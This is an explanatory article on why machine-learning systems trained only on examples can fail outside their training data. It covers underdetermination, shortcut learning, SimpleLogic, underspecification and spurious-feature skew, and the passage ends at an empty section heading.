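# Learned systems without explicit domain rules: why they can fail outside their training data, and whether adding rules helps

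## Domain rules, learning from examples, and what brittleness means

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Most current systems that recognise images, drive cars or produce text work this way. Many of their tasks have rules that people can state. For example, the digits in a row of a Sudoku puzzle must all differ, a falling body obeys the laws of motion, and a driver must stop at a red light. Often designers don't give the system these rules, only examples that mostly obey them. The system may then do very well on familiar cases but break a rule on an unfamiliar one. Researchers disagree about how far the missing rules explain such failures and how much adding them helps.

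### How a model learns from examples

Take a very small task: to predict how far a stone has fallen from the time since someone dropped it. Each example is a pair, a time x and a measured distance y. The model is a formula f with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, which textbooks write as θ. A neural network is a formula of this kind with anything from a few dozen parameters to many billions. Training starts from arbitrary values. For each example the program computes the prediction f(x; θ) and compares it with y by means of a loss function, such as the squared difference between the two. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over all n examples,

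(1/n) · Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²,

and repeats this until the average stops falling. Gravity appears nowhere in the expression. Any parameters that make the predictions match the measurements will do.

The training distribution is the range of cases that the training examples come from, and how often each case occurs. An input is out of distribution if inputs like it occur rarely or never in the training distribution. For example, if every measurement comes from the first two seconds of a fall, a ten-second fall is out of distribution.

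Developers check a trained model on a test set of examples that they held back from training. Lohn (2020) pointed out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that they almost always draw this set at random from the same collection as the training examples, although many situations in real use will differ from both. For example, ignoring air resistance, a dropped stone falls 4.9t² metres in t seconds. Suppose a model trained on falls of up to two seconds follows this curve exactly over that range, then continues in a straight line with the slope it had at two seconds. It would have zero error on the test set, but at ten seconds it would predict about 176 metres instead of 490. A bigger test set from the same source would not reveal the error, because it would contain no ten-second falls either.

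Rare cases slip through in a similar way. If the model fails on a kind of input that makes up one case in 100,000, a random test set of 10,000 examples will miss that kind altogether about nine times in ten. A short proof in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows what can follow. Start from the present mix of cases, μ, pick one case on which the system fails, and give it a share η in a new mix while everything else shrinks in proportion:

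μ′ = (1 − η)μ + η·(the failing case).

No class of cases has changed its share by more than η, yet the system now fails at least η of the time. The proof applies to any system with at least one failing case, learned or not. It also shows that a one per cent shift adds at most one percentage point of failures. The harm from a change of conditions therefore depends on how many failing cases there are and how far real use moves towards them.

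### Rules, and which of them have exceptions

A domain rule is a statement that holds for every case in a field, regardless of the data. In Sudoku, for example, no digit repeats in a row, a column or a three-by-three block. This rule has no exceptions because it defines what a solution is.

A law of physics differs slightly from a rule of Sudoku because measurement can show where the law stops holding. Newton's second law, for example, states that force equals mass times acceleration. Gomes (2026) observes in *Knowledge-Centric AI for Scientific Discovery* that Newton's laws were based on observations made on Earth but turned out to govern celestial bodies as well. Physicists found by measurement that the second law has no exceptions within a known range, but that Einstein's relativity is needed near the speed of light or under extreme gravity.

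Legal rules have exceptions by design. A driver must stop at a red light, unless a police officer waves the car through. Anyone who encodes a legal rule for a machine has to include its exceptions, and it is easy to forget some. A legal rule also still applies when people break it. If half the drivers in a set of recordings roll through a red light, the duty to stop is unchanged, but a model fitted to those recordings may well roll through too.

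### What makes a failure brittle

A brittle failure is a large error that follows a small or harmless change in conditions, without warning from the system. Researchers often use the term more loosely. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) associates brittleness with very small changes, while *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) applies the word to any loss of performance when inputs depart from the training distribution. Lohn calls a component brittle if it works well within some bounds and breaks easily outside them.

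Low average accuracy is a separate fault from brittleness. Lohn noted that the best image classifiers of 2020 still misclassified more than 1% of pictures from the same source as their training data. A system that processed ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the least strict failure rate in aviation standards, so these classifiers would fall short even if conditions never changed. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) measured brittleness in 12 language models and found that high accuracy did not imply low brittleness. The models' brittleness ranking hardly changed when the measurement covered only the 238 scenarios that all 12 answered correctly. The average brittleness rate was 32.4% on safety decisions and 15.1% on commonsense questions.

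Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate random error from brittleness in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run the same task several times under identical conditions. If the system succeeds with frequency p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A brittle system can score 1 because it fails on the altered input every time. To measure brittleness, they divide accuracy after a harmless change by accuracy before it. The changes include reordering the fields in a data file and replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan". In *Brittlebench* (2026), rewordings and other edits that kept the meaning lowered scores on common benchmarks by up to about 21%.

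Deliberate attacks also belong in a separate category because attackers search for inputs that cause errors, so the failure rate depends on their skill and effort as well as on the system. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* lists attacks separately from ordinary shifts in the inputs, in their base rates or in the task itself, and Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their measurements. An attack may still expose a weakness that ordinary use would eventually trigger.

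The definition of brittleness should include the absence of a warning because people can act on a warning. For example, a driver-assistance system that detects its own uncertainty can hand control to the driver. Conformal prediction is one technique for producing such warnings. The system outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and an unusual input should yield a conspicuously large set. Whether neural networks fail abruptly is also open to dispute. Lohn argued from experiments that their performance declines gradually as inputs move away from the training data, at a rate sometimes comparable to that of humans.

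### Degrees of being data-driven

A purely data-driven system learns its task behaviour by fitting examples, with no task rule written into its loss, structure, inputs or output checks. Few systems fit that description completely. Even the model of the falling stone contains some physics, because whoever chose to give it the time but not the stone's weight already knew that weight makes no difference when air resistance is negligible. Whoever kept feathers out of the examples made a similar decision about the data.

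A learned system's structure also contains assumptions. *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security* (Myne, Leahy and Soklaski, 2022) gives the example of the convolutional neural network, an image-recognition design that applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. Its inventors built in the assumptions that simple features such as edges are local and that an edge is the same thing wherever it appears. These assumptions narrow what the network can learn, even though neither is a rule about specific objects such as cats or road signs.

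DeepMind reduced the knowledge built into its game-playing programs in stages. AlphaGo, in 2016, had records of human games, expert knowledge of Go and the rules. AlphaZero learned three games with a single algorithm and still had the rules of each. MuZero learned without the rules and built its own model of how a position changes after a move. Myne and colleagues treat this trend as the opposite of their own approach, which is to add knowledge, and they object to the computing power it took. But MuZero trained inside game software that enforced the rules and reported who had won, so the rules shaped every example it learned from.

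Language models complicate this further because their training text contains many written rules, including those of Sudoku. Gomes describes a continuum, with statistical mapping from inputs to outputs at one end and explicit manipulation of knowledge at the other, which is more accurate than a division into two categories.

### When rules were the brittle part

In the 1980s people used "brittle" to describe expert systems, which, unlike learned systems, ran on if-then rules that programmers had extracted from human specialists and typed in by hand. John McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called these systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually did not detect when a problem was outside that scope. His example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections. Used as intended, it scored better than practising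 physicians and about as well as specialists. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before the two weeks were over.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, attributed brittleness to missing background knowledge. They considered a rule that any medical program might contain: if the doctor asks "do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, conclude that the patient has x. The rule fails when a patient misunderstands the question, misremembers or lies. Programmers then add an "unless" clause, usually after a wrong diagnosis. The Cyc project aimed to encode common sense by hand on a huge scale, so that a program could infer such exceptions from general facts about memory and conversation. They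 had also considered machine learning, but decades of work had convinced them that it would not scale up without a large base of knowledge to start from.

Others turned to learning. Michie, in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, proposed that programs extract specialists' knowledge from examples of their decisions. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, went further in a 1986 chapter titled "Escaping Brittleness". His learning classifier system began with random if-then rules over strings of 0, 1 and a wildcard, so that the condition 1#1 matched both 111 and 101. Matching rules bid to act. Those that led to reward gained strength and passed part of it back to the rules that had acted before them, while a genetic algorithm recombined strong rules into new ones. According to Holland (2006), this should help with novelty because the system can combine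 groups of rules as building blocks in a new situation, so nobody has to write a rule for each situation in advance. Forrest and Mitchell (2016), in *Adaptive Computation*, add that new rules could be held in reserve without disturbing well-practised behaviour.

Bull and Kovacs's *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems* reports that the full system proved hard to get working as Holland had envisaged, and that interest waned until simpler versions appeared in the 1990s. The criticism of expert systems that Holland's system was meant to address persisted. When DARPA (2022), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on trustworthy AI, it faulted data-driven learning for lacking robustness and symbolic systems for failing to cope with real-world uncertainty, and proposed combining the two.

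### The argument against learning from examples alone

The case against purely data-driven systems takes many forms today. Gomes calls the belief that enough data can fully replace knowledge "misguided", and Myne and colleagues write that systems trained this way often fail to generalise beyond their training distribution. The argument has four premises.

1. Examples leave the rule undetermined. Several different rules fit the same examples equally well, a situation known as underdetermination.
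2. Training picks among the fitting functions by ease, not truth. What it reaches first may be a shortcut: a pattern that predicts the answer in the training distribution but is not the rule.
3. Beyond the data, the chosen function departs from the rule. This matters most in extrapolation, which is prediction for inputs beyond the range that the training examples covered.
4. Use brings such inputs, and the system gives no warning.

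The conclusion is that the system will fail in a brittle way.

In the falling stone example, too, the true curve and the curve that straightens out after two seconds both match every measurement, so the measurements don't show which is right. If training settles on the wrong one, the system will give a confident answer for a ten-second fall that is more than 300 metres too small.

Each step of the argument can fail separately. Even when the training data fit more than one function, training may settle on the true rule, and it might do so regularly if that rule is also the easiest function to find. A learned function that differs from the rule may differ only slightly, or only on inputs that nobody gives it. A system that flags unfamiliar inputs may still get them wrong, but not in a brittle way. Whether the argument works also depends on whether the conclusion is that such systems must fail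 or only that they tend to.

The argument usually comes with a second claim, that stating the rule removes the fault. Gomes supports this claim by noting that scientific laws hold far outside any particular set of measurements. Myne and colleagues reviewed studies of systems that combine knowledge with data and found reports of accuracy gains between 0.6% and 20%, and of training with 40% to 96% less data. The studies usually asserted robustness on new kinds of input, the benefit that matters most to this claim, without giving a figure. Gomes also grants that models with physics built in can be hard to train and do not always fully satisfy the physical laws.

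The second claim does not follow, even if all four premises are true. A rule helps only if the system reads its inputs correctly, its version of the rule covers the case, and it obeys the rule. MYCIN failed in the case of the patient with cholera even though it applied its rules exactly as written.

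## Underdetermination: why examples do not fix the rule

The first premise is trivially true in one sense, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Small artificial tasks are good for checking whether this matters in practice, because researchers know the rule and can list the alternatives.

### Two letters that never appeared in training

*Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) begins with a puzzle in which the words AA, GG, LL and MM are good and AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Asked about YY and YZ, most people immediately answer that YY is good and YZ is bad, although neither Y nor Z appears in the examples. Real languages have rules of this kind too. An English speaker may say "salad salad" to mean an ordinary lettuce salad rather than a fruit salad, and the listener has to notice that the two words are the same.

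Brugiapaglia and colleagues proved that a broad class of learning methods can't solve the puzzle. Write D for the training set and L(D, w) for the rating that a learner gives the word w after training on D. Let τ be a relabelling that swaps Y and Z when they are the second letter of a word and changes nothing else, so that τ(YY) = YZ. The theorem has two conditions:

1. The relabelling leaves the training set as it was: τ(D) = D. This is true here because no training word contains Y or Z.
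2. Relabelling the training words and the test word together makes no difference to the rating: L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

The proof takes one line:

L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY).

The first step uses condition 1 and the second uses condition 2. The learner gives both words the same rating, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

Whether a neural network meets the second condition depends on how it receives the letters. In the simplest code, called one-hot, each letter is a list of 26 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in that letter's own place. A two-letter word is then a list of 52 numbers, and in an ordinary network each of the 52 places has its own weights. The places for Y and Z as second letters are 0 in every training word. Their weights therefore keep their random starting values, or shrink at the same rate if training penalises large weights, so training does nothing to distinguish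 the two sets. Because the starting values are random, the result for networks concerns probabilities. One network may rate YY above YZ, but another is equally likely to do the opposite. More training words don't help unless some of them have Y or Z as the second letter.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested how much the code matters by training networks on the 24 matching words from AA to XX and 48 mismatched words, repeating this 40 times with new random choices. The ratings of YY, ZZ, YZ and ZY showed no pattern with one-hot codes, or with a code that represented the letters as random directions at right angles to one another. A third code switched on three of 26 bits for each letter, so Y usually shared bits with letters that had appeared in training. With this code, the networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, although they still made errors. The examples followed the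 same rule in all three cases, and only the code for the letters changed.

### Assumptions that fill the gap

A network's design can also supply what the examples lack. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, used a task that the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed in 1998, copying a five-digit binary number. The training set contained the 16 even numbers, and the test set contained the 16 odd ones. An ordinary fully connected network copied every even number correctly but only 12% of the odd ones. Even binary numbers end in 0, so the weights attached to the last digit never changed during training. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, scored 100%.

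The fully connected network could in principle compute everything the convolutional one could, but the convolutional network succeeded because its design assumes that every position follows the same rule. Mitchell and Bowers point out that this assumption suits the task but is not logically necessary. If every position had its own arbitrary symbols, so that the input !h*7@ produced the output 8j?:y, people would struggle with an unseen symbol too. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016), a forerunner of the YY and YZ theorem, mentions a built-in copying operation and a special code for identical letters as other remedies.

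In many cases, the theorem does not apply to the transformer, the design behind current language models. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studied tasks in which the answer depends on which symbols match, and tested networks on symbols absent from training. It proved that fully connected networks fail regardless of the amount of data, but that a transformer succeeds if it sees enough examples with enough different symbols. Its bound on the transformer's error has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, and another that shrinks in proportion to 1/√ρ, where ρ is large when no single symbol appears often. A million examples built from the same few symbols would therefore not be enough.

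The proof of impossibility does not hold for transformers because their attention mechanism compares the symbols in an input with one another, so it can use a table of which positions hold the same symbol. Swapping Y and Z throughout leaves this table unchanged, but the swap turns YY into ZZ, never into YZ.

The positive result is limited to a very wide transformer with one layer, in which training adjusts only the final weights. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that large transformers fail when the answer is an unseen symbol, even if the task is just to copy it. Adding one trainable number to each attention head, the unit that makes the comparisons, fixes this. *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* (2023) reports that graph neural networks, which process networks of linked points, can't learn the two-letter rule under certain conditions but can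 learn to tell whether two linked cycles have equal length.

Whether a set of examples fixes a rule therefore depends on the learner as well as the examples. The first premise is correct about examples alone, but no learner relies only on them.

### SimpleLogic: a task with every case in range

In the YY and YZ puzzle, the training set leaves out the letters that the test uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Their task, SimpleLogic, consists of small logic problems in English, each with some facts, some if-then rules and a question. In one problem, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the question is whether she is dull. The several dozen rules include "if lonely, then tame", "if tame, then friendly" and "if friendly, then dull", so the answer is yes, after three steps. The number of steps is the problem's depth,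 which ranges from 0 to 6. Each problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives as meaningless labels, and each rule has one to three conditions.

The researchers used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is tiny by today's standards, so they first showed that it was big enough for the task by choosing its weights by hand. The first layer sorts the text into facts and rules, and each later layer carries out one step of reasoning. In each step, attention checks whether a rule's conditions are already proved. A proved condition gets a value between 0.8 and 1, and an unproved one gets a value between 0 and 0.2. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true. Three proved conditions add up to at least 2.4, while two proved and one unproved add up to at most 2.2. The layer marks the rule's conclusion as proved only if the total passes a threshold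 between these two values. With these weights, BERT correctly answered every problem of up to ten steps.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to get BERT to learn the procedure from examples. Picking problems uniformly at random would not have worked well, because over 99.99% of them would have had the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They used two other methods:

- Rule-Priority picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules first, fills them in at random and then works out the answer.
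- Label-Priority first decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice, then picks facts and rules that agree with this.

Both methods can produce any SimpleLogic problem. The researchers used each method to generate 560,000 examples, 80,000 for each depth, and divided them into training, validation and test sets. The table gives the trained models' accuracy in per cent.

| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
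|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

At depth 6, accuracy falls from 95.5% to 57.3% when only the sampling method changes. The logic is the same in both test sets, so a model that had learned the correct procedure would do equally well on both. In the last row, the model did worse on two-step problems than on six-step problems, which would be odd if it were working through the steps.

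### Why counting rules gives away the answer

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules in a problem. In logic of this kind, adding a rule can make more statements provable but never undoes a proof, so problems with more rules tend to have "yes" as the right answer more often. In the Rule-Priority set, the answer was "yes" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. This pattern follows from the logic, not from a mistake in collecting the data, and will appear in almost any collection of such problems unless someone deliberately removes it. The number of facts has a similar effect. Rules with more conditions make "yes" less likely, because it is harder to satisfy them all.

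To check that BERT was using the number of rules, the researchers built a version of the Rule-Priority set in which yes and no were about equally common at each number of rules up to 80. The model trained on the original set scored 88.3% on this balanced version at depth 6, down from 95.5%. A model trained on the balanced version scored 68.1% on Label-Priority problems at depth 6, compared with 57.3% for the original model, but most of the gap remained.

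The number of problems researchers must generate rises quickly as they remove more patterns at once. Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer yes. The share rises to 97.5% if the rules also have a particular average length, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. In the last group, only nine problems in 1,000 have the answer no. A balanced set can keep these nine and nine with the answer yes, so the researchers would have to generate about 56 times as many problems as they kept. They argued that there are countless such patterns, many too complicated for anyone to think of.

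SimpleLogic does not show underdetermination in the strict sense, because counting rules gives wrong answers on some training problems, and with unlimited examples only the correct procedure would make no errors. The training set therefore contained evidence against what BERT had learned, but not enough to change the outcome. Part of the explanation must be that training favours easy patterns. In practice, training can end with the wrong function if it fits the examples almost as well as the right one.

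### Would more varied examples help?

Each model had seen only one kind of sample, so Zhang and colleagues also trained BERT on a mixture of both. It scored 95.6% on the mixture at depth 6. They then altered Label-Priority slightly, so that problems tended to have more alternative proofs. On this third sample, the model's accuracy at depth 6 was 55.2%. They found no evidence that adding further samples would make the model learn to reason. But they had combined only two kinds of sample and used one small model, so the experiment can't show that variety never works. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that variety does work for transformers on matching tasks, where it consists of different symbols.

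A more successful response was to change what each example contains. A SimpleLogic example gives a problem and a yes or no answer, but not the steps between them. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, added the steps of the proof. They first repeated the original experiment and found the same failure. A model trained on Rule-Priority and tested on Label-Priority had an accuracy of 50.0% at depth 6. They then trained BART, a language model of similar size that can write text, in two ways.

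Training a version to write out the whole proof before answering did not fix the problem. When trained on Rule-Priority, this version scored 63.4% on Label-Priority problems at depth 6 and averaged 75.2% over all depths, lower than the 84.7% of the model that gave only a yes-or-no answer. The version trained on Label-Priority seemed to have learned a different pattern, that the answer to deeper problems is more often no.

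The other version learned only to name the next rule to apply. A conventional program checked that the rule applied, added its conclusion to the facts and returned the updated problem to the model. This system scored at least 99.8% overall for every combination of training and test sample. It still made occasional errors, such as leaving out one of a rule's conditions or writing "courageous" where the rule had "fearless". At least 99.1% of its proofs had no faulty or missing steps.

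The successful version probably worked because the number of rules helps little in deciding which rule comes next. Working one step at a time also turns a six-step problem into a series of one-step problems of the same kind. However, this version also had a program to keep track of the proof. Enström and colleagues did not test single steps without the program, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The system is also not purely data-driven, because the program applies rules of logic and the training steps came from an algorithm that already followed the correct procedure. The result supports the view that answers alone provided too little information, and that people who know the rule can provide more.

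### Equal scores, different rules

BERT's errors on familiar problems were some sign that it had not learned the rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) designed a task that gives no such sign, because two rules fit every training example. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as correct or incorrect. Under the equal-count rule, a string is correct if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nested rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules, like (()), or neither, like ((). The string )( satisfies only the equal-count rule, because its closing bracket comes first.

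All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they disagreed on 1,000 test strings that satisfied the equal-count rule and not the nested one. Sixty-six models accepted all of these strings, as the equal-count rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, in line with the nested rule, but only three rejected every one. The rest gave mixed answers, some of them close to one rule or the other.

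Eighteen of the models with mixed answers accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks weights. They can't have judged familiar strings this way, because they would have accepted many incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A model may therefore follow a rule on unfamiliar inputs that doesn't even fit its training examples.

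Which rule a model followed depended on details that had little to do with brackets. Models with one layer never learned the nested rule, and those with two layers tended towards it more than those with three. Weight decay pushed models with one or three layers towards the equal-count rule, but models with two layers towards the nested rule. Changing only the random starting weights or only the order of the examples sometimes altered the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

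The same split appeared in 79 language models that learned to turn English statements into questions. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front gives the right question. In "The dogs that the unicorn does see do wait", only moving the main clause's auxiliary works. The models scored perfectly on sentences where the two rules agree, but where the rules differ, some models followed one and some the other.

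Calling the equal-count models wrong assumes that the nested rule was intended. A programmer would assume this because computer languages need properly nested brackets, but nothing in the examples indicated it. Looking inside the models gave some indication of which rule each had learned. Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to search two- and three-layer models for attention heads that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Of the models with such a head, 96% rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. The method missed about a third of the models that rejected most of those strings, and it required the researchers to know beforehand which two rules to look for.

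### Underspecification in larger systems

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in systems closer to practical use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They test for this by repeating the training with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices, and comparing the models under changed conditions. If the data alone caused a failure, all the models should fail in the same way, so differences between them show that the data did not fully determine how the models behave under those conditions.

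The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on altered ones. The researchers found similar variation among systems that diagnosed eye disease from photographs when they tested those systems on photographs from a type of camera not used in training.

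These figures support a narrower conclusion than the bracket experiments do. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 lost roughly 56 points on pixelated pictures, and the differences between copies were small by comparison. Underspecification explains those differences, but not most of the loss, which all the copies shared. Retraining with new seeds also produces only some of the models that would fit the data, so the true range may be wider. A larger classifier that was first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures did better, with 86.2% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 55.5% on pixelated ones. Its accuracy still varied more on pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

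D'Amour and colleagues also give an example in which the form of the rule is known exactly. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate

β − 1/D.

We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. For example, growth of about 10% a day fits both β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.15 with D = 20. With the first pair, about 0.4% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, about 30%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D to the early part of an outbreak simulated with the model itself, so its equations were certain to be right. Forecasts that matched the early data equally well had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D from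 which the fitting started. Epidemiologists therefore also use other evidence, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious and how many people they meet.

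## Shortcuts: why training prefers an easier pattern to the rule

The second premise is that gradient descent, the usual training method, settles on a pattern that is quick to find, whether or not it is the rule. BERT's counting of rules in SimpleLogic looked like such a shortcut. Experiments and proofs help explain why networks learn shortcuts.

### Stars and moons

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer matched the category, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their shape.

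At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, which was lower for the moons because they were smaller. All three would work equally well on a test set with the same layout. Geirhos and colleagues call shape the intended solution, but they acknowledge that this is "in the eye of the beholder", since the pictures fit the other rules just as well.

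The network probably relied on position because it was fully connected and would have had to learn a star's shape separately in each place. A convolutional network can't easily use this shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues write that which pattern is easiest to learn depends on the network's design, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. With the usual classification loss, for example, a network tends to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor, even if other features would also help.

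### Misleading features that are sometimes wrong

Gradient descent tends to fit simple functions before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. Colour is easier to extract from a picture than an animal's outline, so a network may learn to detect the grass instead of the cow. Another common explanation is that the animal's shape is a noisy signal, so the background adds information that the shape doesn't provide.

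Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, pointed out that networks also rely on backgrounds when neither explanation applies. They studied tasks that ought to be easy, in which the true feature is simple to use and always gives the right answer, while the misleading feature has only two values and is sometimes wrong. They used linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and choose an answer based on the sign of the total. The classifiers still gave weight to the misleading feature, for two reasons that Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew and statistical skew.

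### Geometric skew

With enough training, a linear classifier that can separate its examples approaches the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Hard examples require larger weights. If a fence hides half of a cow, the signal from its shape is weak, and only a large weight will raise the score to 1. In two standard image datasets, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the necessary weights grew with the number of examples, probably because larger sets contain more hard cases.

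A small group of exceptions will contain few hard cases, and the misleading feature can take advantage of this. Let the shape feature be 3 for a clearly visible cow and 1 for a half-hidden one. Let the background be +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and give camels the same values with the signs reversed. Most cows are on grass, including all the half-hidden ones, and the few cows on sand are clearly visible. A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 1 to give the half-hidden cows a score of 1. But a weight of 0.5 on each feature also works:

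- half-hidden cow on grass: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1
- clearly visible cow on sand: 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1

The squares of these weights add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so this is the max-margin classifier. It makes no errors on the training set, but a half-hidden cow on sand scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the classifier can't tell it from a camel. Longer training won't help, because training converges towards this classifier.

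Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version. Using only the true feature, take the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions and divide it by the size needed to fit all the examples. Call the result r. Leaving out some small terms, the weight w on a misleading feature with values ±1 satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, w is at least 0.8. Reversing the misleading feature then lowers the score by at least 1.6, so a score of 1 falls to −0.6 or lower and the model gives the wrong answer. If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole set, r is 1 and w must be 0.

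The proof covers only linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues saw similar failures in neural networks. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell cats from dogs. Most of the training pictures had a blue tint, and the rest had a green one. The tint was unrelated to the animal, yet accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test picture had the green tint. They traced the drop to a hidden correlation between the animal and the difference between two colour channels.

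### Statistical skew

In a dataset without the hard examples, the true feature always equals the label, which is +1 or −1. The misleading feature equals the label in 90% of the examples and has the opposite sign in the other 10%. The max-margin classifier ignores the misleading feature, so there is no geometric skew.

Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. The logistic loss for an example with label y and score s is ln(1 + e^(−ys)). When all scores are zero, each example moves each weight by half the product of the label and the feature, times the learning rate. The average moves are therefore in proportion to

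- true feature: ½ × 1 = 0.5
- misleading feature: ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4

After one step, the weights on the true and misleading features are in the ratio 1 to 0.8. Suppose a new input with the label +1 has its usual true feature, 1, but its misleading feature is reversed to −1. The score is proportional to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the classifier is still right. If the misleading feature is −2 instead, the score is proportional to 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, and the classifier is wrong. A reversal to −1 also causes an error if the true feature is only half as strong as usual, as it might be for a half-hidden animal, because the score is then proportional to 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

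Further training reduces the problem because the exceptions now have the largest losses and so change the weights most. But all these changes shrink as the scores improve. The misleading weight levels off at about 1.1, while the true weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time. The values in the table come from the equations Nagarajan and colleagues derived for the two weights, with a learning rate of 0.001.

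| Training steps | Misleading weight divided by true weight | Reversal needed to cause an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | more than 1.25 times normal size |
| 15,000 | 0.50 | more than 2 times |
| 100,000 | 0.28 | more than 3.5 times |
| 1 million | 0.17 | more than 5.8 times |
| 100 million | 0.10 | more than 10 times |

The ratio approaches zero but never reaches it. The classifier can handle a reversal twice the normal size after about 15,000 steps, but it needs about 100 million steps to handle one ten times the normal size.

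To check for statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a training set in which each picture appeared once with a misleading feature that matched the label and once with the opposite feature. They then duplicated the matching pictures until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry, so any extra reliance on the misleading feature had to come from the proportions. Networks trained on the unbalanced set performed worse when the feature changed, with both handwritten digits and small photographs.

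Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that in these easy tasks, linear classifiers don't rely on the misleading feature if neither skew is present. So the second premise describes a tendency that depends on the data, and it also depends on the training method. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger learning rates made networks rely less on misleading features. This is a little surprising, because Geirhos and colleagues had associated large learning rates with simple patterns.

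### Pneumonia and asthma

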